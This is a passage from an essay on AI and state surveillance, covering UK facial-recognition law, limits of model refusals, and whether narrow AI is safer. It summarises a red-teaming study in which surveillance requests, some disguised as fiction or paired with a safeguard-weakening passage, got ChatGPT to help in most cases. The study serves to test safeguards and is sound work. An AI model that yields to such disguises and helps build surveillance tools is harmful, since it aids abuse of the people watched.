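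The government plans to legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested software, and a separate code would cover businesses such as shops. The law would also limit face recognition to areas where officers believe wanted people "could be present". That could describe almost any busy street in a city the size of London, so the effect will depend on how much evidence officers need. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies, but only for biometrics and similar technologies, so a benefits agency that compared tax records would probably fall outside it.

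### Safeguards inside the software

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a request for help with surveillance often looks harmless. An airport and a secret police force might ask for help with a network of cameras in the same words. Whether the request is harmful depends on its purpose, which the person asking doesn't have to mention. The same problem arises with requests for romance-baiting messages and for searches that unmask anonymous accounts.

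Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested whether ChatGPT would give substantive help with 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, writing monitoring software, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Half were plain requests, and half used known tricks for getting round safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. Hussain entered them on the free public website without logging in, between March and May 2026, and judged the answers by reading each one.

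ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73%), or 73 of the 110 in total. When Hussain added a standard passage meant to weaken the safeguards to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight of them succeeded. The plain and disguised requests covered different tasks, so the gap between 60% and 73% does not measure how well the disguises work.

ChatGPT helped with only 8 of the 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, where the wording often makes the harm plain. It helped with 12 of the 15 about physical infrastructure, which can read like ordinary engineering. The highest rate for any category was 11 out of 12, for requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. These groups are small, but we would expect this pattern if the safeguards responded more to suspicious words than to what a system could do.

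The rates apply only to these 110 requests, not to surveillance requests in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to bring out a range of answers. ChatGPT answered most of them only once, OpenAI did not disclose which version was running, and one person scored the answers. Two language models that scored the same answers agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, so the scoring seems reasonably consistent.

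It is less clear how much ChatGPT's help added, because Hussain did not compare it with an ordinary web search and accepts that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums. A skilled engineer might gain little, but a government with few technical staff could gain more, because a chatbot collects scattered information and adapts it to what the user wants to build. Hussain adds that the AI Act bans certain finished systems but may not address a model that gives people instructions for building them.

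An AI developer can learn more about a user's purpose from all of their requests together than from any single one. In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations. Debugging is a routine request, but the same users also had ChatGPT write sales material explaining how the results would reach the Chinese authorities. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen these requests.

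Narrow systems leave even less room for safeguards of this kind. A face matcher receives a photograph, and a photograph of a woman at a demonstration doesn't show whether the police want to question her about a theft or punish her for being there. The supplier can limit who has access, record every search and require a case number. These measures help against an officer who looks up his former wife, but they do little when the organisation that reads the records is committing the abuse.

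### Is narrower AI safer?

One way to make AI safer is to limit its autonomy, skill or breadth. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend research on limiting autonomy, for example by confining AI agents to controlled environments and making sure people can interrupt them. They also recommend research on limiting skill in a dangerous field, by keeping knowledge about weapons out of a model's training data or making the model reliably "unlearn" it. Building a system for a single task limits its breadth.

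Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that a good deal of harm comes from the decision to deliver AI as an all-purpose chatbot. A chatbot typically gives one confident answer and hides the steps behind it, so people stop checking and gradually lose the skill to do so. It also lets someone with no technical knowledge make a fake video or a sexual image of a real person. They recommend stronger institutional safeguards and more tools designed for particular tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

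Ghosh and colleagues' argument is persuasive about general dependence on chatbots, since people don't ask face-matching systems for personal advice. It is weaker on misplaced trust. They contrast a chatbot's single answer with a search engine's list of sources, which users must compare for themselves. But a police face search also returns a list, and people often choose wrongly from it. Ghosh and colleagues also begin their history of chatbots with ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from the 1960s whose users felt that it understood them, so that illusion doesn't require a general model.

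Single-purpose tools can also be built to cause harm. Ghosh and colleagues describe websites that do nothing except turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. The sites run on general image models, but their narrow function makes them easier to misuse because the customer only has to upload a picture.

Narrowness does remove some dangers. A program that can only match faces can't form its own plans, help somebody design a virus or spend weeks courting a lonely person. It is also easier to test. NIST can measure a face matcher's errors across millions of comparisons because the program has only one task, whereas nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot.

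The remaining dangers arise when a system does its one task and people act on the result. Being narrow did not stop these systems from harming Lipps through a false match, Glukhin through a correct one, or the people subject to Robodebt's faulty rule. An agency can also combine several narrow systems, as the authorities in Xinjiang did, and gain much of the breadth that each one lacks. A narrow system is usually more predictable and easier for its operator to control. That makes it safer when the operator is accountable to the people the system affects, but it also makes it more useful to a government that wants to find its critics.
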